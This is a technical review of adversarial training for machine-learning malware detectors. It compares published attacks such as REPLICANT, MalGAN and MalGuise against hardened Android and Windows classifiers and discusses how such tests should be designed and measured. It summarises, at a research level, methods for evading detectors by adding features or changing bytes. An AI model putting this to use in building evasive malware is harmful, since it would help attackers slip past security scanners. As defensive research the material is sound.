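The learned search is REPLICANT, and the greedy search is an older method that picks fragments by how much each contributes to a benign verdict. Training against the learned search gave better protection at every step, but its advantage over training against the greedy search shrank from about 41 points to about five once the attacker had all the fragments.

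When the defender had trained with all the fragments, the same attack with the full stock succeeded only 9.9% of the time, so the attacker's larger stock cannot by itself explain the rise. The detectors could learn to resist these fragments, but training on one half did very little to protect them against the other half.

Each figure averages seven types of detector, two training years and ten repetitions, so the result is unlikely to be an accident of one detector or training run. However, it applies to a powerful attacker, who can see the detector's scores and test as many versions as needed. When limited to the shared half of the modifications, the greedy attack succeeded 14.6% of the time after training against the learned search and 26.6% after training against the greedy search. As the attacker gained more modifications, the two training methods became similarly protective against the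 greedy attack.

Withholding half of the stock is realistic because attackers can take code from any benign app, and a defender can't collect it all in advance. McFadden and colleagues conclude that defenders must keep repeating adversarial training as attackers acquire new capabilities.

The experiment also exposes a weakness in grouping modifications into families by how they are made. Two fragments can be transplanted in the same way but add quite different permissions, system calls or network addresses to the detector's input, so the resulting modifications may have almost no features in common. McFadden and colleagues do not report how much the features added by the two halves overlap, so the experiment doesn't show how different a new fragment must be before protection fails.

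### Choosing one family or chaining several

So far, each attack has used a single family. An attacker with several families can either pick the best one for each file or apply a number of them in succession. To compare the options, let $T_1, \dots, T_k$ be the modifications in each of $k$ families, and let $t(x)$ be the file $x$ after modification $t$. An attacker who picks one family and one modification from it can reach the union of what the families produce:

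$$\Delta_{\cup}(x)=\{\,t(x) : t\in T_1\cup\dots\cup T_k\,\}$$

An attacker who chains up to $N$ modifications can reach their composition:

$$\Delta_{\circ}(x)=\{\,t_n(\cdots t_2(t_1(x))\cdots) : t_1,\dots,t_n\in T_1\cup\dots\cup T_k,\; 1\le n\le N\,\}$$

A chain can consist of just one modification, so the composition contains everything in the union. The worst case can therefore only stay the same or get worse:

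$$\max_{x'\in\Delta_{\cup}(x)} L\big(f_\theta(x'),y\big)\;\le\;\max_{x'\in\Delta_{\circ}(x)} L\big(f_\theta(x'),y\big)$$

Li and Li (2020), in *Adversarial Deep Ensemble*, prove the general version of this inequality, which holds whenever one set of permitted changes contains another. They use it to argue that defenders should train on the largest set of changes they can. The proof assumes the search finds the true worst case, but an actual search may miss it, especially in a larger set.

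The number of possible attacks grows quickly when attackers combine modifications. An attacker with seven modifications has seven options when applying one, but 7 to the power of 5, or 16,807, possible sequences when applying five in a row with repeats allowed. Each modification usually has its own settings, such as which bytes to append, so the number of possible files is far larger.

If each modification only adds features and adding the same ones twice has no effect, then order and repetition don't matter, and chains of up to five modifications produce at most 119 different outcomes. With a realistic set of modifications, however, the number of combinations still soon becomes unmanageable. The 3,143 Android fragments alone form almost five million pairs.

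Some attacks already combine several kinds of change. The replacement attack of Lucas and colleagues can substitute equivalent instructions, reorder independent ones, change the order in which a program saves values, and swap the registers that hold them. Over several iterations, it can apply more than one of these changes to the same part of a program. Lucas and colleagues think this explains a small benefit of longer replacement training, which reduced the success of displacement attacks from 88% with one iteration to 82% with ten. A six-point difference on 100 test files is weak evidence that training on combined changes broadens protection slightly.

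### Training on three attacks at once

The obvious defence against an attacker who can use several families of attack is to train on all of them. Lucas and colleagues hardened MalConv on an equal mix of displacement and replacement, each with up to five iterations, and appending, with up to 1% of added bytes. They used as many training batches as for the detectors trained on only one attack.

| Attack | Success before hardening | Success after joint training | Success after training on that attack alone |
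|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | 90% | 14% | 9% |
| Replacement | 26% | 13% | 7% |
| Appending | 84% | 21% | 30% |

Joint training fixed most of the weaknesses that training on one attack had left. The most protective training on a single attack used displacement with ten iterations, and appending still succeeded 55% of the time against the resulting detector. The most successful attack against the jointly trained detector succeeded 21% of the time.

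The comparison with separate training slightly understates how well joint training worked. The 9% and 7% are for detectors trained with up to ten iterations, while joint training stopped at five. Displacement training with five iterations gave 13%, about the same as the 14% from joint training, even though only a third of the joint detector's adversarial examples came from displacement.

Appending succeeded less often after joint training than after training on appending alone. Lucas and colleagues connect this with their findings that MalConv needed fewer examples to learn to resist appending than to resist the other attacks, and that displacement training also gave some protection against appending.

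Joint training reduced detection of unmodified malware from 96.1% to 91.2%, so the share the detector missed more than doubled, from 3.9% to 8.8%. Detectors trained only on displacement or replacement still caught about 95%, while the one trained only on appending caught 90.1%, so the appended bytes probably caused most of the loss. Detection was still improving towards the end of training, rising from 83.8% after 10,000 batches to 89.1% after 25,000 and 91.2% after 55,000, so longer training might recover a little more.

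The three success rates also understate what an attacker who can choose among the attacks could achieve. If the attacks succeed on different files, an attacker who tries each in turn would evade detection more than 21% of the time, and possibly as much as 48%, the sum of the three rates. Lucas and colleagues do not report how much the successes overlap. They also tested each attack separately and did not chain them on the same file.

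They came closer to testing a combination with an outside attack that draws on seven changes to the structure of a Windows file. These include renaming its sections, adding new ones and breaking its checksum, a number used to check the file's integrity. The jointly trained detector's robust accuracy, the share of modified malware it caught, was 49%, compared with 23% for the original.

Some of these changes were not entirely new to the detector. The appending attack used in training puts its bytes in a new section at the end of the file, which is much like adding a section. Five of the seven changes also occasionally break the program, so some of the files that evaded detection may not have worked. Lucas and colleagues did not run this attack on the detectors trained on a single family of attacks, so it is impossible to tell whether the mixture of attacks caused the improvement or training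 on appending alone would have done as well.

Displacement and replacement had their lowest success rates against separately trained detectors, so Lucas and colleagues suggest that an ensemble, a group of detectors each trained on a different attack, might work better than one detector trained on all of them.

### When the attacker chains attacks

Li and Li had already tested a related kind of ensemble on Android malware, and against an attacker who combines methods. They define two such attackers. Let $h$ be an attack method and $M$ a set of permitted changes, so that $h(M;x)$ is the version of $x$ that the method produces. The "max" attack tries every available method with every available set and keeps the version that the detector gets most wrong:

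$$(\tilde h,\tilde M)=\arg\max_{h,\,M}\; L\big(f_\theta(h(M;x)),\,y\big)$$

The iterative "max" attack repeats the "max" attack, starting each round from the worst result of the previous one. Each round tries every method again, so the new worst result may come from a different method. The attack stops after a fixed number of rounds, five in these experiments, or when the loss no longer changes. The single-round "max" attack corresponds to the union, and the iterative one to the composition.

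Li and Li's experiments combined four versions of PGD that search the feature space in different ways. One, for instance, changes a single feature at a time. All four could make the same changes to an app's features, including adding new features and hiding some existing ones. The results are therefore more about combining search methods than combining families of transformations.

Li and Li hardened a neural network by training it on the "max" attack. They also trained two ensembles the same way, each combining its networks' outputs in a weighted sum. In the second, which they call diversified, four members each also trained on examples from a different version of PGD, and a fifth trained on unmodified apps. For comparison, they trained another network on one version of PGD alone.

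The experiments used two collections of apps, Drebin and AndroZoo, and the attacks targeted 800 malicious apps from each. The table gives robust accuracy. Its "best single PGD" rows show the result for whichever of the four PGD versions lowered each detector's accuracy the most.

| Apps | Attack | Network trained on one PGD version | Network trained on "max" | Ensemble | Diversified ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
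| Drebin | Best single PGD | 49.0% | 72.4% | 81.8% | 84.5% |
| Drebin | "Max" | 45.0% | 71.1% | 71.0% | 79.6% |
| Drebin | Iterative "max" | 15.0% | 65.1% | 38.3% | 52.8% |
| AndroZoo | Best single PGD | 26.0% | 52.4% | 88.4% | 88.1% |
| AndroZoo | "Max" | 26.0% | 42.3% | 83.9% | 82.8% |
| AndroZoo | Iterative "max" | 25.8% | 29.8% | 59.6% | 72.8% |

Without hardening, the Drebin network caught none of the malware modified by any of these attacks. Training on the "max" attack protected much better than training on one version of PGD in most of these tests. But chaining the methods weakened every hardened detector further, some far more than others. On Drebin, the single network trained on "max" lost only six points when the attacker moved from "max" to its iterative version, while the first ensemble lost almost 33.

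A defender who tested on Drebin without chained attacks would have chosen the wrong model. Both ensembles resisted the most damaging individual PGD attack better than the single network did, and the diversified ensemble also did better against "max". But when the attacker chained the methods, the single network caught more malware than either ensemble. On AndroZoo, both ensembles did much better than the single network under every attack in the table.

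Li and Li attribute the mixed results to the strength of the ensemble's members. They measure error by comparing each network's outputs on modified malware with those of an ideal detector. Assuming that the members' errors are not negatively correlated, they prove that the ensemble's error is at least the best member's error divided by the number of members. With five members, it could be as low as a fifth of the best member's. The theorem sets no upper limit, so an ensemble of weak members can still perform very badly. Li and Li conclude that ensembles help when their members are robust enough.

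The theorem allows for both outcomes but does not predict which dataset should favour ensembles. The single hardened network was weaker on AndroZoo, where the ensembles helped most, and stronger on Drebin, where they did worse against the chained attack. The explanation might lead one to expect the reverse, although the single network is not a member of either ensemble. Li and Li do not report the members' individual performance, which would have been a more direct test.

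Adding a fifth method made the chained attack even stronger, especially on AndroZoo. The method moves an app's features towards combinations that are common among benign apps, and none of the detectors was trained on it. Adding it reduced robust accuracy on AndroZoo to 19.1% for the single network, 36.5% for the first ensemble and 30.1% for the diversified one. On Drebin, it lowered each figure by only about two points.

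Five rounds of attacks involve more searching than one, so Li and Li's experiment doesn't separate the benefit of switching methods from that of searching longer. The attacks also had no fixed limit on how many features they could change, but those that beat the hardened detectors did not rely on rewriting the whole app. On Drebin, the five-method attack changed an average of 45 of 10,000 features when it targeted the diversified ensemble, compared with 2,600 for the unhardened network.

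On AndroZoo, a simpler attack reduced robust accuracy more than chaining the four PGD methods did, for all three detectors. It copied features from benign apps, trying 30 of these apps for each malicious one, and needed no access to the detector's gradients. Robust accuracy fell to 22.9% for the single network and to 48.9% and 46.3% for the two ensembles.

The hardened detectors also raised more false alarms. On Drebin, the unhardened network wrongly flagged 0.32% of benign apps, while the single network trained on "max" flagged 3.66% and the two ensembles flagged 4.96% and 3.69%. On AndroZoo, the rate was 0.48% for the unhardened network and between 2.13% and 4.32% for the hardened detectors. Li and Li did not adjust the thresholds to equalize these rates, which makes the hardened detectors look more robust than they would at equal false-positive rates. They may have caught some of the modified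 malware only because they flag more apps overall.

To test the combined attack on commercial products, Li and Li submitted 800 modified apps to VirusTotal, a service that runs files through more than 70 antivirus scanners. They designed the modifications to evade the diversified ensemble, without access to the scanners. Most of the modified apps were flagged by fewer than 25 scanners, whereas only about 1% of the original apps were flagged by fewer than 24. The effect varied greatly between products, and no app evaded all of them.

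Many of those modified apps may not have worked, however. Li and Li picked ten at random and ran them in an emulator alongside the originals. Two of the originals did not run, so they excluded those pairs. Of the remaining eight modified apps, three ran, two installed but did not run, and three could not be installed. Eight apps are too few to estimate reliably how many of the 800 still worked, but five failures cast doubt on the VirusTotal result as a measure of working malware.

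## Does the robustness survive attackers who adapt to the hardened detector?

Attackers can often check their malware against the detector they want to evade. After a vendor hardens the detector, attackers can find out which of their modifications no longer work and try others. Many tests of hardened detectors don't include this response.

### Three kinds of test attacker

Adversarial training turns a detector $f_0$ into a hardened detector $f_1$. The easiest test for $f_1$ to pass is a replay, in which the tester searches for modified malware that evades $f_0$ and submits the same files to $f_1$. A harder test reruns that search with $f_1$ as the target. In the hardest test, the tester attacks $f_1$ with a search that is new or was not used in its training. Only the second and third tests simulate an adaptive attacker.

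An inequality shows why a good result against replayed files says so little. Let $x'_0$ be a version of program $x$ that evaded $f_0$. It is one of the permitted versions $\Delta(x)$, so

$$L\big(f_1(x'_0),y\big)\;\le\;\max_{x'\in\Delta(x)} L\big(f_1(x'),y\big)$$

A replay measures only the left side, but security depends on the right side. The two can differ greatly because adversarial training directly lowers the loss on examples like $x'_0$. At the extreme, a detector could catch every old file by memorising them, yet miss every new version. Rerunning the attack usually gives a better estimate of the right side, but a weak search will still underestimate it, as the 15 attacks on PAD-SMA did.

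Replaying files understates how often a live attack would succeed, even without adversarial training. McFadden and colleagues let an attacker practise on a stand-in detector before attacking the real one. On average across 1,764 pairs of detectors, apps that had fooled the stand-in evaded the real detector 43.3% of the time, while continuing the attack on the real detector, with up to 20 queries per app, succeeded 78.8% of the time. Even when the two detectors differed only in their training data, the replayed apps succeeded 59.4% of the time and the live attack 96.6%.

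In another experiment, McFadden and colleagues hardened the detectors but kept the attack's learned strategy fixed, and the attack's average success rate fell from 99.9% to 0.1%. When the attack could learn a new strategy against the hardened detectors, it succeeded 9.9% of the time on average. The 0.1% and 9.9% figures cover different test periods, so the comparison is approximate. The fixed strategy could still choose different modifications for each app, which makes it more flexible than replaying a set of old files.

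### When both sides retrain

*Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN* (Hu and Tan, 2017) gives an early and extreme example. Its attack, MalGAN, trains a neural network, the generator, to add features to malware until the detector classifies it as benign. The attacker knows which features the detector uses and sees its verdicts, but doesn't know how it works inside. The detector uses 160 features, each recording whether a program calls a particular system function.

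Hu and Tan attacked a random forest detector with a generator that adds features to malware. The forest caught 95.38% of the test malware before modification but only 0.19% after. They then retrained the forest on generated samples, and it caught 100% of them. When they retrained the generator against the new forest, detection dropped to 0% within one pass through the generator's training data. They repeated the cycle ten times with the same result.

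The 100% comes from a replay test and the 0% from rerunning the attack. Hu and Tan explain that the attacker controls what kind of samples the generator produces and can change the kind whenever the detector learns to detect it. The forest may have learned to recognise the additions that one version of the generator favoured, which the next version could avoid.

The choice of attack method mattered even before any retraining. Hu and Tan also tried an older method, which follows the gradients of a neural network that imitates the forest, and the forest still caught 90.96% of the test malware. Testing with that method alone would have made the forest seem robust without any adversarial training.

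In *Mal-D2GAN*, Hoang, Pham and Bui (2025) repeated the retraining cycle on 20,000 Windows programs, again with 160 features. Their generator learns from two internal detectors instead of one. They tested it alongside MalGAN and a later variant, Mal-LSGAN, against five types of detector. After retraining, every detector caught 100% of the existing generated samples. The table shows how much malware from the retrained generators the detectors caught.

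| Detector | Mal-D2GAN | MalGAN | Mal-LSGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.29% | 16.96% | 100% |
| Decision tree | 0.88% | 36.90% | 20.07% |
| AdaBoost | 0.00% | 20.72% | 14.37% |
| Gradient boosting | 0.00% | 43.61% | 100% |
| K-nearest neighbours | 14.66% | 87.29% | 11.14% |

Mal-D2GAN evades random forest detectors almost every time, but a defender who tested the random forest only with Mal-LSGAN would conclude that it survives an attacker who retrains. MalGAN did worse here than in Hu and Tan's experiments, where it reduced the forest's detection rate to zero, so the data or implementation details must matter too.

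Both studies modify feature vectors and don't build the modified programs. Their generators only add features, to avoid breaking the malware, but they can add any combination of the 160. The near-total evasion therefore shows how little retraining helped the detectors, but not how often working malware would evade them.

### A learned search against seven Android detectors

McFadden and colleagues' experiments with transplanted code fragments are closer to real malware. Their attack, REPLICANT, learns a policy by trial and error. The policy is a rule for choosing which fragment to add and when to query the detector, based on the app's current features. The capability set stays fixed, so the policy can only get better at choosing among the same fragments.

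Across all pairs of unhardened detectors, REPLICANT succeeded 78.8% of the time and the greedy search, APG, succeeded 65.2% of the time. Choosing fragments at random succeeded 59.4% of the time, so the fragments themselves accounted for much of the attacks' success. The gap between the searches was widest for DRMD, a detector trained by reinforcement learning. Using a stand-in detector of the same type for practice, APG evaded DRMD 25.2% of the time and REPLICANT evaded it 90.2% of the time.

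McFadden and colleagues then hardened seven types of detector, separately against each search, using the Drebin features. In each of 15 training rounds, the search attacked the current detector, and the evasive samples it found went into the training data for the next version. For these experiments, both attacks had full access to the detector, including its scores. The table shows how often each attack succeeded after the last round.

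| Detector | Trained on APG: APG succeeds | Trained on APG: REPLICANT succeeds | Trained on REPLICANT: APG succeeds | Trained on REPLICANT: REPLICANT succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 100.0% | 99.9% | 10.1% | 9.8% |
| SecSVM (linear, with limited weights) | 49.3% | 48.4% | 9.3% | 8.9% |
| Random forest | 7.8% | 77.4% | 3.7% | 1.9% |
| DeepDrebin (neural network) | 13.6% | 12.1% | 17.2% | 7.2% |
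| RAMDA (neural network) | 19.6% | 86.9% | 14.0% | 16.0% |
| HCC (neural network) | 46.6% | 25.7% | 51.2% | 18.2% |
| DRMD (reinforcement learning) | 12.2% | 86.4% | 8.8% | 7.6% |
| Average | 35.6% | 62.4% | 16.3% | 9.9% |

The robustness of the random forest, RAMDA and DRMD overfitted to the search used in training. After training on APG, they let through less than 20% of the malware that APG modified but more than 75% of the malware that REPLICANT modified. REPLICANT had no new fragments to work with, but it found combinations that APG had not tried during training.

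Training the linear SVM on APG failed completely, even against APG itself, so its results can't be used to judge whether protection carries over to a new search. Without the SVM, the averages after APG training would be about 25% for APG and 56% for REPLICANT. DeepDrebin, by contrast, resisted both attacks about equally well after the same training.

Training on REPLICANT gave broader protection on average, but HCC is a clear exception and shows that training on a stronger attack doesn't guarantee protection against a weaker one. REPLICANT succeeded against the hardened HCC only 18.2% of the time, while APG, the older and usually weaker search, succeeded 51.2% of the time.

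An attacker who could choose the better search for each detector would have an average success rate of 65.7% against detectors trained on APG and 16.6% against those trained on REPLICANT. McFadden and colleagues attribute the difference to variety. APG always makes the choice that looks best at the time and keeps reusing a small group of fragments, while REPLICANT tries many different combinations as it learns. The two methods may also have produced different numbers of training examples, which could explain part of the difference.

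The broader protection came with worse ordinary detection. In the first month of testing, the detectors' average F1 score was 80.4% without hardening, 77.3% after training on APG and 74.8% after training on REPLICANT.

### MalGuise against hardened Windows detectors

*A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Ling, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that adversarial training on Windows left its own attack, MalGuise, highly effective. The three detectors tested were MalConv and two that analyse a map of the paths a program's execution can take, MalGraph and Magic. The attacker sees only the detector's output and knows little else about it beyond the general kind of analysis it performs.

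Before hardening, MalGuise succeeded more than 97% of the time against each of the three detectors. Ling and colleagues then retrained the detectors from scratch with MalGuise samples in the training data. The attack still succeeded 55.33% of the time against MalGraph, 83.10% against Magic and 50.68% against MalConv. Retraining cut the attack's success rate by less than half for every detector, and by only about a sixth for Magic. In Lucas and colleagues' experiments, training on the same attack used in testing cut its success rate by between 60% and 85%.

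These figures slightly overstate the threat from working malware. Ling and colleagues took a sample of the files that had evaded the original detectors, ran them in an isolated environment, and compared their behaviour with that of the unmodified programs. Between 91% and 94% behaved the same way.

The high success rate against the original MalConv came from adapting the attack. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the standard version of MalGuise succeeded only 34.36% of the time. Ling and colleagues then limited the added code to the types of instruction that had appeared most often in successful attacks, and the rate rose to 97.76%. The adapted attack used the same family of modifications and the same search method, so even a modest adjustment can change how robust a detector appears.

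Adversarial training still did better than the other defences in the study. When Ling and colleagues removed useless code and simplified each program's structure before classification, the MalGuise attack succeeded between 74.63% and 93.85% of the time. They also wrote detection rules using full knowledge of the attack. The rules caught about two thirds of the modified malware but wrongly flagged almost 3% of benign programs, which is too many for most uses.

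### Do repeated rounds converge?

If one round of retraining isn't enough, a defender can retrain again. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues, April 2026) studies this as a repeated game between an attacker and a defender. The defender is a random forest. The attacker uses MAB-malware, which learns which changes to a Windows file, such as adding benign content or substituting equivalent code, tend to evade detection.

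Let $D$ be the original training data and $A_i$ the evasive samples that the attacker finds against detector $f_i$. Each new detector trains on the original data and all the evasive samples found so far:

$$f_i=\mathrm{Train}\big(D\cup A_0\cup\dots\cup A_{i-1}\big),\qquad A_i=\mathrm{Attack}(f_i,D)$$

The game ends when the attacker finds no new evasive samples. Jurečková and colleagues ran it separately for three malware families (groups of related malicious programs, not of modifications). The table compares the attack's success against the original detector, the detector after one retraining, and the detector after the full game.

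| Malware | Original detector | One retraining | Full game | New evasive samples in each round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 95.83% | 6.25% | 0.00% | 130, 139, 5, 4 |
| Strab | 77.36% | 45.28% | 1.89% | 128, 118, 25, 99, 1 |
| DCRat | 96.00% | 90.00% | 0.00% | 155, 155, 155 |

The rounds converged, but not smoothly. For DCRat, the attacker found as many evasive samples in the third round as in the first, and then none. For Strab, the number fell to 25 and rose again to 99 before the attack ran out of options. A defender who stopped early could have wrongly concluded that retraining was useless or that it had nearly eliminated evasion.

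The tests were small. Each family's dataset had 250 malicious and 250 benign files, and the percentages imply that about 50 of the malicious files were in the test set. The 1.89% for Strab is then a single file. Jurečková and colleagues report that evading the final Strab detector took an average of 3,118 queries, up from 31 for the original, but that average would come from the same file. About 50 benign test files are also too few to show whether the detectors would meet a false-positive limit of 1%, let alone 0.1%.

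Jurečková and colleagues describe the final state as an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can gain much by changing its strategy alone. Their experiment shows this only for MAB-malware, which generated both the training and the test samples. Other attacks may search more effectively. When McFadden and colleagues adapted MAB-malware to Android and gave it the same code fragments as REPLICANT, it succeeded against unhardened detectors 71.2% of the time, compared with 78.8% for REPLICANT.

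An attack can also stop producing new evasive samples because its search is too short. McFadden and colleagues found that REPLICANT produced very few new evasive samples after five rounds if its training time stayed the same. When they doubled the training time every five rounds, it kept producing new ones through all 15. Jurečková and colleagues' games ended after three to five rounds, so a longer search might have prolonged them.

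Hu and Tan's cycle showed no sign of converging after ten rounds, although their detector was also a random forest. Their generator could add any combination of features, while MAB-malware chooses from a limited set of changes to real files. Jurečková and colleagues also kept all the earlier evasive samples in the training data, and Hu and Tan don't say whether they did. If they trained each new forest on only the latest samples, the generator could have evaded it with feature combinations that earlier forests had learned to detect.

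Shrinking changes from round to round can mean that the defender is running out of improvements rather than winning. *NetGuise* (2026) describes a similar contest over classifiers of network traffic, in which the attacker trains a new generator against each retrained classifier. The defender's gain from retraining fell from 19.6% in the first round to 10.4%, 5.6% and finally 3.3%. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) argues more generally that adversarial training alone can't stop attackers who learn from a system's decisions. It recommends defences that adapt during an attack, but also finds that attackers can adapt to these and recover part of their earlier success.

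### Attackers who train their own copies

Attackers don't always need access to the hardened model, because they may be able to train a similar one. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) studies this threat against Magika, a neural network that identifies a file's type so that Gmail's malware pipeline can send it to the right specialised scanner. Magika doesn't detect malware itself, but if it mistakes a PDF for another type of file, the PDF may never reach the PDF scanner.

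Google had published the same version of Magika that Gmail used, which gave attackers full access to the model. Nasr and colleagues could make it misidentify 90% of files in seven common formats by changing at most 13 bytes in each, while keeping the files valid. With Google's permission, they sent a malicious PDF through Gmail to an account of their own. The 90% measures attacks on Magika alone, and the test against Gmail's whole pipeline was a single demonstration under particular conditions.

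They then looked for a defence that would work if Google kept its new model private. They assumed that attackers know the training method and can collect similar data, but don't know the model's parameters or any secret settings. These attackers can train their own copies of the model, find changes that fool the copies and hope that the same changes fool the private model. This is a form of replay that attackers can improve by training more copies.

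Retraining Magika with a different random starting point helped only against attackers with few resources. Changing ten bytes fooled the private model 35% of the time when the attacker had one copy, compared with 90% when the attacker had full access, and the attack became much more effective as the number of copies grew. Secretly changing which parts of the file the model reads also failed, because an attacker who trained enough copies could still succeed more than 90% of the time.

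Nasr and colleagues tried adversarial training too, with a limit of 5, 10 or 15 changed bytes per file. It protected the model against small changes, but attacks succeeded almost every time once they changed more bytes than the training limit. Accuracy on unmodified files fell from 99% to 97% with the 10-byte limit and below 90% with the 15-byte limit, and the team abandoned the method.

However, this was a fairly weak form of adversarial training, because Nasr and colleagues generated the examples against the published model rather than the private one as it was being trained. The result doesn't rule out that training on examples generated against the private model would protect it better.

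The defence that Google deployed uses a secret key to scramble a file's bytes before the model reads them. The scrambling is one round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally takes at least ten. The model learns to identify file types from the scrambled bytes. This isn't adversarial training, because it adds no modified files to the training data. An attacker without the key can train copies of the model with other keys, but changes that fool those copies rarely fool the real model. Even with 512 copies and 50 changed bytes, the attack succeeded only about 20% of the time.

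The protection depends on the attacker not having the key. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with full access could still fool the model, and that one who can send enough queries might too. The defence makes adapting harder, but it doesn't make the model robust to an attacker who has adapted.

Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, take a different route, which needs neither a secret nor adversarial examples. They designed an Android detector, MalSets, whose malware score can never fall when an attacker adds features. If $S$ is the set of features in the original app and $S'$ the set after the attack, then

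$$S\subseteq S'\;\Rightarrow\;\mathrm{score}(S')\ge \mathrm{score}(S)$$

An app that MalSets flags will therefore stay flagged after any attack that only adds features, whatever search the attacker uses and however much they know about the detector. None of the five kinds of attack that Herzog and colleagues tried ever evaded MalSets. The guarantee covers only attacks that add features, such as REPLICANT and MalGAN. An attacker who can remove or disguise features without breaking the malware could still lower the score.

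## How should a hardened detector be tested against unseen attacks?

Few hardened detectors have a guarantee like that of MalSets, so most evidence of robustness has to come from tests. The results depend on which malware the tester attacks, how many files the test includes, the detector's threshold and how good the attack is. A poor choice of any of these can make a defence look more or less general than it is.

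### Measuring how much the training helped

Robust accuracy alone doesn't show what adversarial training achieved, because some detectors resist an attack fairly well without it. Bostani and colleagues therefore compare each hardened detector with its own starting point. Let $R_v$ be the robust accuracy before adversarial training and $R_h$ the robust accuracy after it, in percent and under the same attack. Relative robustness is the gain divided by the room for improvement:

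$$R_{\mathrm{rel}}=\frac{R_h-R_v}{100-R_v}\times 100$$

A value of 100% means that the training stopped every remaining evasion, and a negative value means that it made the detector weaker.

Relative robustness is the gain in robust accuracy from adversarial training divided by the largest gain possible. When all the attacked files are ones the detector originally caught, it equals the share of the attack's success that the training removed. Dyrmishi and colleagues attacked a random forest with AIMED and found a robust accuracy of 76.25% before adversarial training. Training on AIMED raised it to 95.24%, so the relative robustness is (95.24 − 76.25)/(100 − 76.25), or about 80%. Training on PGD raised it to only 76.83%, a relative robustness of 2.4%.

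The scaling matters because detectors start from different robust accuracies. In the same study, Dyrmishi and colleagues also hardened detectors of botnet traffic, the network traffic of computers under an attacker's control. On three datasets, training on PGD raised robust accuracy against a different attack from 0%, 70.84% and 84.85% to 100%. The gains range from 15 to 100 points, but the relative robustness is 100% each time.

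Relative robustness becomes unstable when the original detector is already robust. If only two of 100 files evade the original, one more or one fewer evading the hardened detector changes relative robustness by 50 points. The same relative robustness can also leave very different levels of risk. Removing 80% of an attack's success leaves a success rate of 18% if the attack began at 90%, but 3% if it began at 15%. Testers should therefore also report the robust accuracy of both the original and the hardened detector.

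### Choosing the malware and the threshold

Attack success rates can be misleading when detectors have different detection rates, because each detector's rate is calculated only on the files it caught before the attack. Suppose detector A catches 90 of 100 malware files and the attack gets 18 of them past it, a success rate of 20%. Detector B catches only the 50 most obvious files, and the attack gets five of them past it, a rate of 10%. B looks twice as robust, but A still catches 72 files after the attack and B only 45.

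Li and colleagues avoid this by attacking only the files that every detector catches, the common malware set. If detector $i$ gives file $x$ the score $s_i(x)$ and has the threshold $\tau_i$, the set is

$$C=\bigcap_i\{x : s_i(x)\ge\tau_i\}$$

The weakest detector largely determines the size of the common set. One of the nine detectors compared caught less than a third of unmodified malware on average. In September 2024, the common set held 54 of the month's 1,337 malware samples at a false-positive rate of 0.5%, and 317 at 2%. The largest set in any month had 541. Adding one poor detector to a comparison can therefore change the measured success rates for all the others. The common set is the right basis for ranking detectors, but an estimate of actual risk should also include the malware that only some of them catch.

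Keeping the old threshold after hardening can make a detector look more robust when it is mostly raising more false alarms. Al-Dujaili and colleagues saw this tendency in 2018, when their hardened models missed less malware but flagged more benign files. Li and colleagues instead set a separate threshold for each detector so that all of them have the same false-positive rate on the same benign files.

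The chosen false-positive rate can change the result considerably. Against the weakest PGD defence tested, an attack with the matching budget succeeded 40% of the time at a rate of 0.5%, 27% at 1% and 18% at 2%. The common set also changes with the rate, so the threshold may not explain the whole difference. Testing at a strict rate also requires many benign files. With 1,000 benign files, a rate of 0.1% allows only one false alarm, so a single unusual program could determine the threshold.

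Even on a common set, the detector with the lowest attack success rate may be the worst choice. When Li and colleagues added older MalGuise samples to the recent ones in training, MalGuise's success rate fell from 5.1% to 3.2%, and relative robustness rose from about 60% to 75%. But detection of unmodified malware fell from 70.0% to 31.3%. Multiplying each detection rate by the share of attacks that fail suggests that the hardened detector would catch about 66% of attacked malware without the older samples and 30% with them, compared with 61% for the detector without hardening. These estimates are rough because the success rates come from the common set, but the gap is large.

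The labelling and age of the test malware also affect the results. McFadden and colleagues normally label an app as malware if at least two antivirus products flag it. When they required four, REPLICANT's average success rate against unhardened detectors rose from 78.8% to 94.1%. Its success rate also rose as the detectors aged, from 70.0% on malware from the training year to 89.4% on malware from two years later. Readers may therefore learn little about defences by comparing studies that differ in these respects.

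### How many files are enough?

The best result of Lucas and colleagues, an attack success rate of 5%, corresponds to five evasions among 100 files. Another 100 files might have produced two or ten. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. For an observed rate $\hat p$ among $n$ independent files, one standard formula, the Wilson interval, is

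$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96$$

Five evasions among 100 files give an interval of about 2% to 11% for the true evasion rate. With 50 evasions among 1,000 files, the interval narrows to between 3.8% and 6.5%. Three evasions among 54 files, the size of the smallest common set, give 2% to 15%. If none of 50 files evades detection, the true rate could still be about 7%.

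The five runs that Lucas and colleagues made of each attack don't count as 500 independent files, which would shrink the interval to between 3.4% and 7.3%. If $m$ runs on each of $n$ files have outcomes with correlation $\rho$, they are worth about

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent files. If the same five programs evade detection every time, $\rho$ is 1 and the 500 outcomes are worth only 100 files.

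Closely related malware can also make a test less informative than its size suggests. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) trained a detector on malware from 17 families. It caught 99.2% of the unmodified malware in its own test set, but only 27.5% in a more varied collection. They attribute the difference largely to the similarity of the samples in the 17-family collection.

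Training adds randomness, so McFadden and colleagues repeat their experiments with ten random seeds, which change the training data, the starting parameters, the attack's learning and the test set. Repeating the experiments helps separate real differences from chance. The greedy search succeeded against the hardened HCC detector 51.2% of the time when the detector was trained on REPLICANT and 46.6% when it was trained on the greedy search itself. The margins of error were 5.6 and 4.6 points, so the difference is weak evidence that either training method was better.

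Bostani and colleagues recommend fixing the random seeds in large studies rather than repeating runs, because repetition takes too much computation. They trained more than 1,000 models over six months, and each model took between 4 and 140 hours. Fixed seeds make a result reproducible, but they don't show whether it depended on a lucky seed. A reasonable compromise is to fix the seeds for a broad search, then repeat the few comparisons that the conclusions depend on with different seeds.

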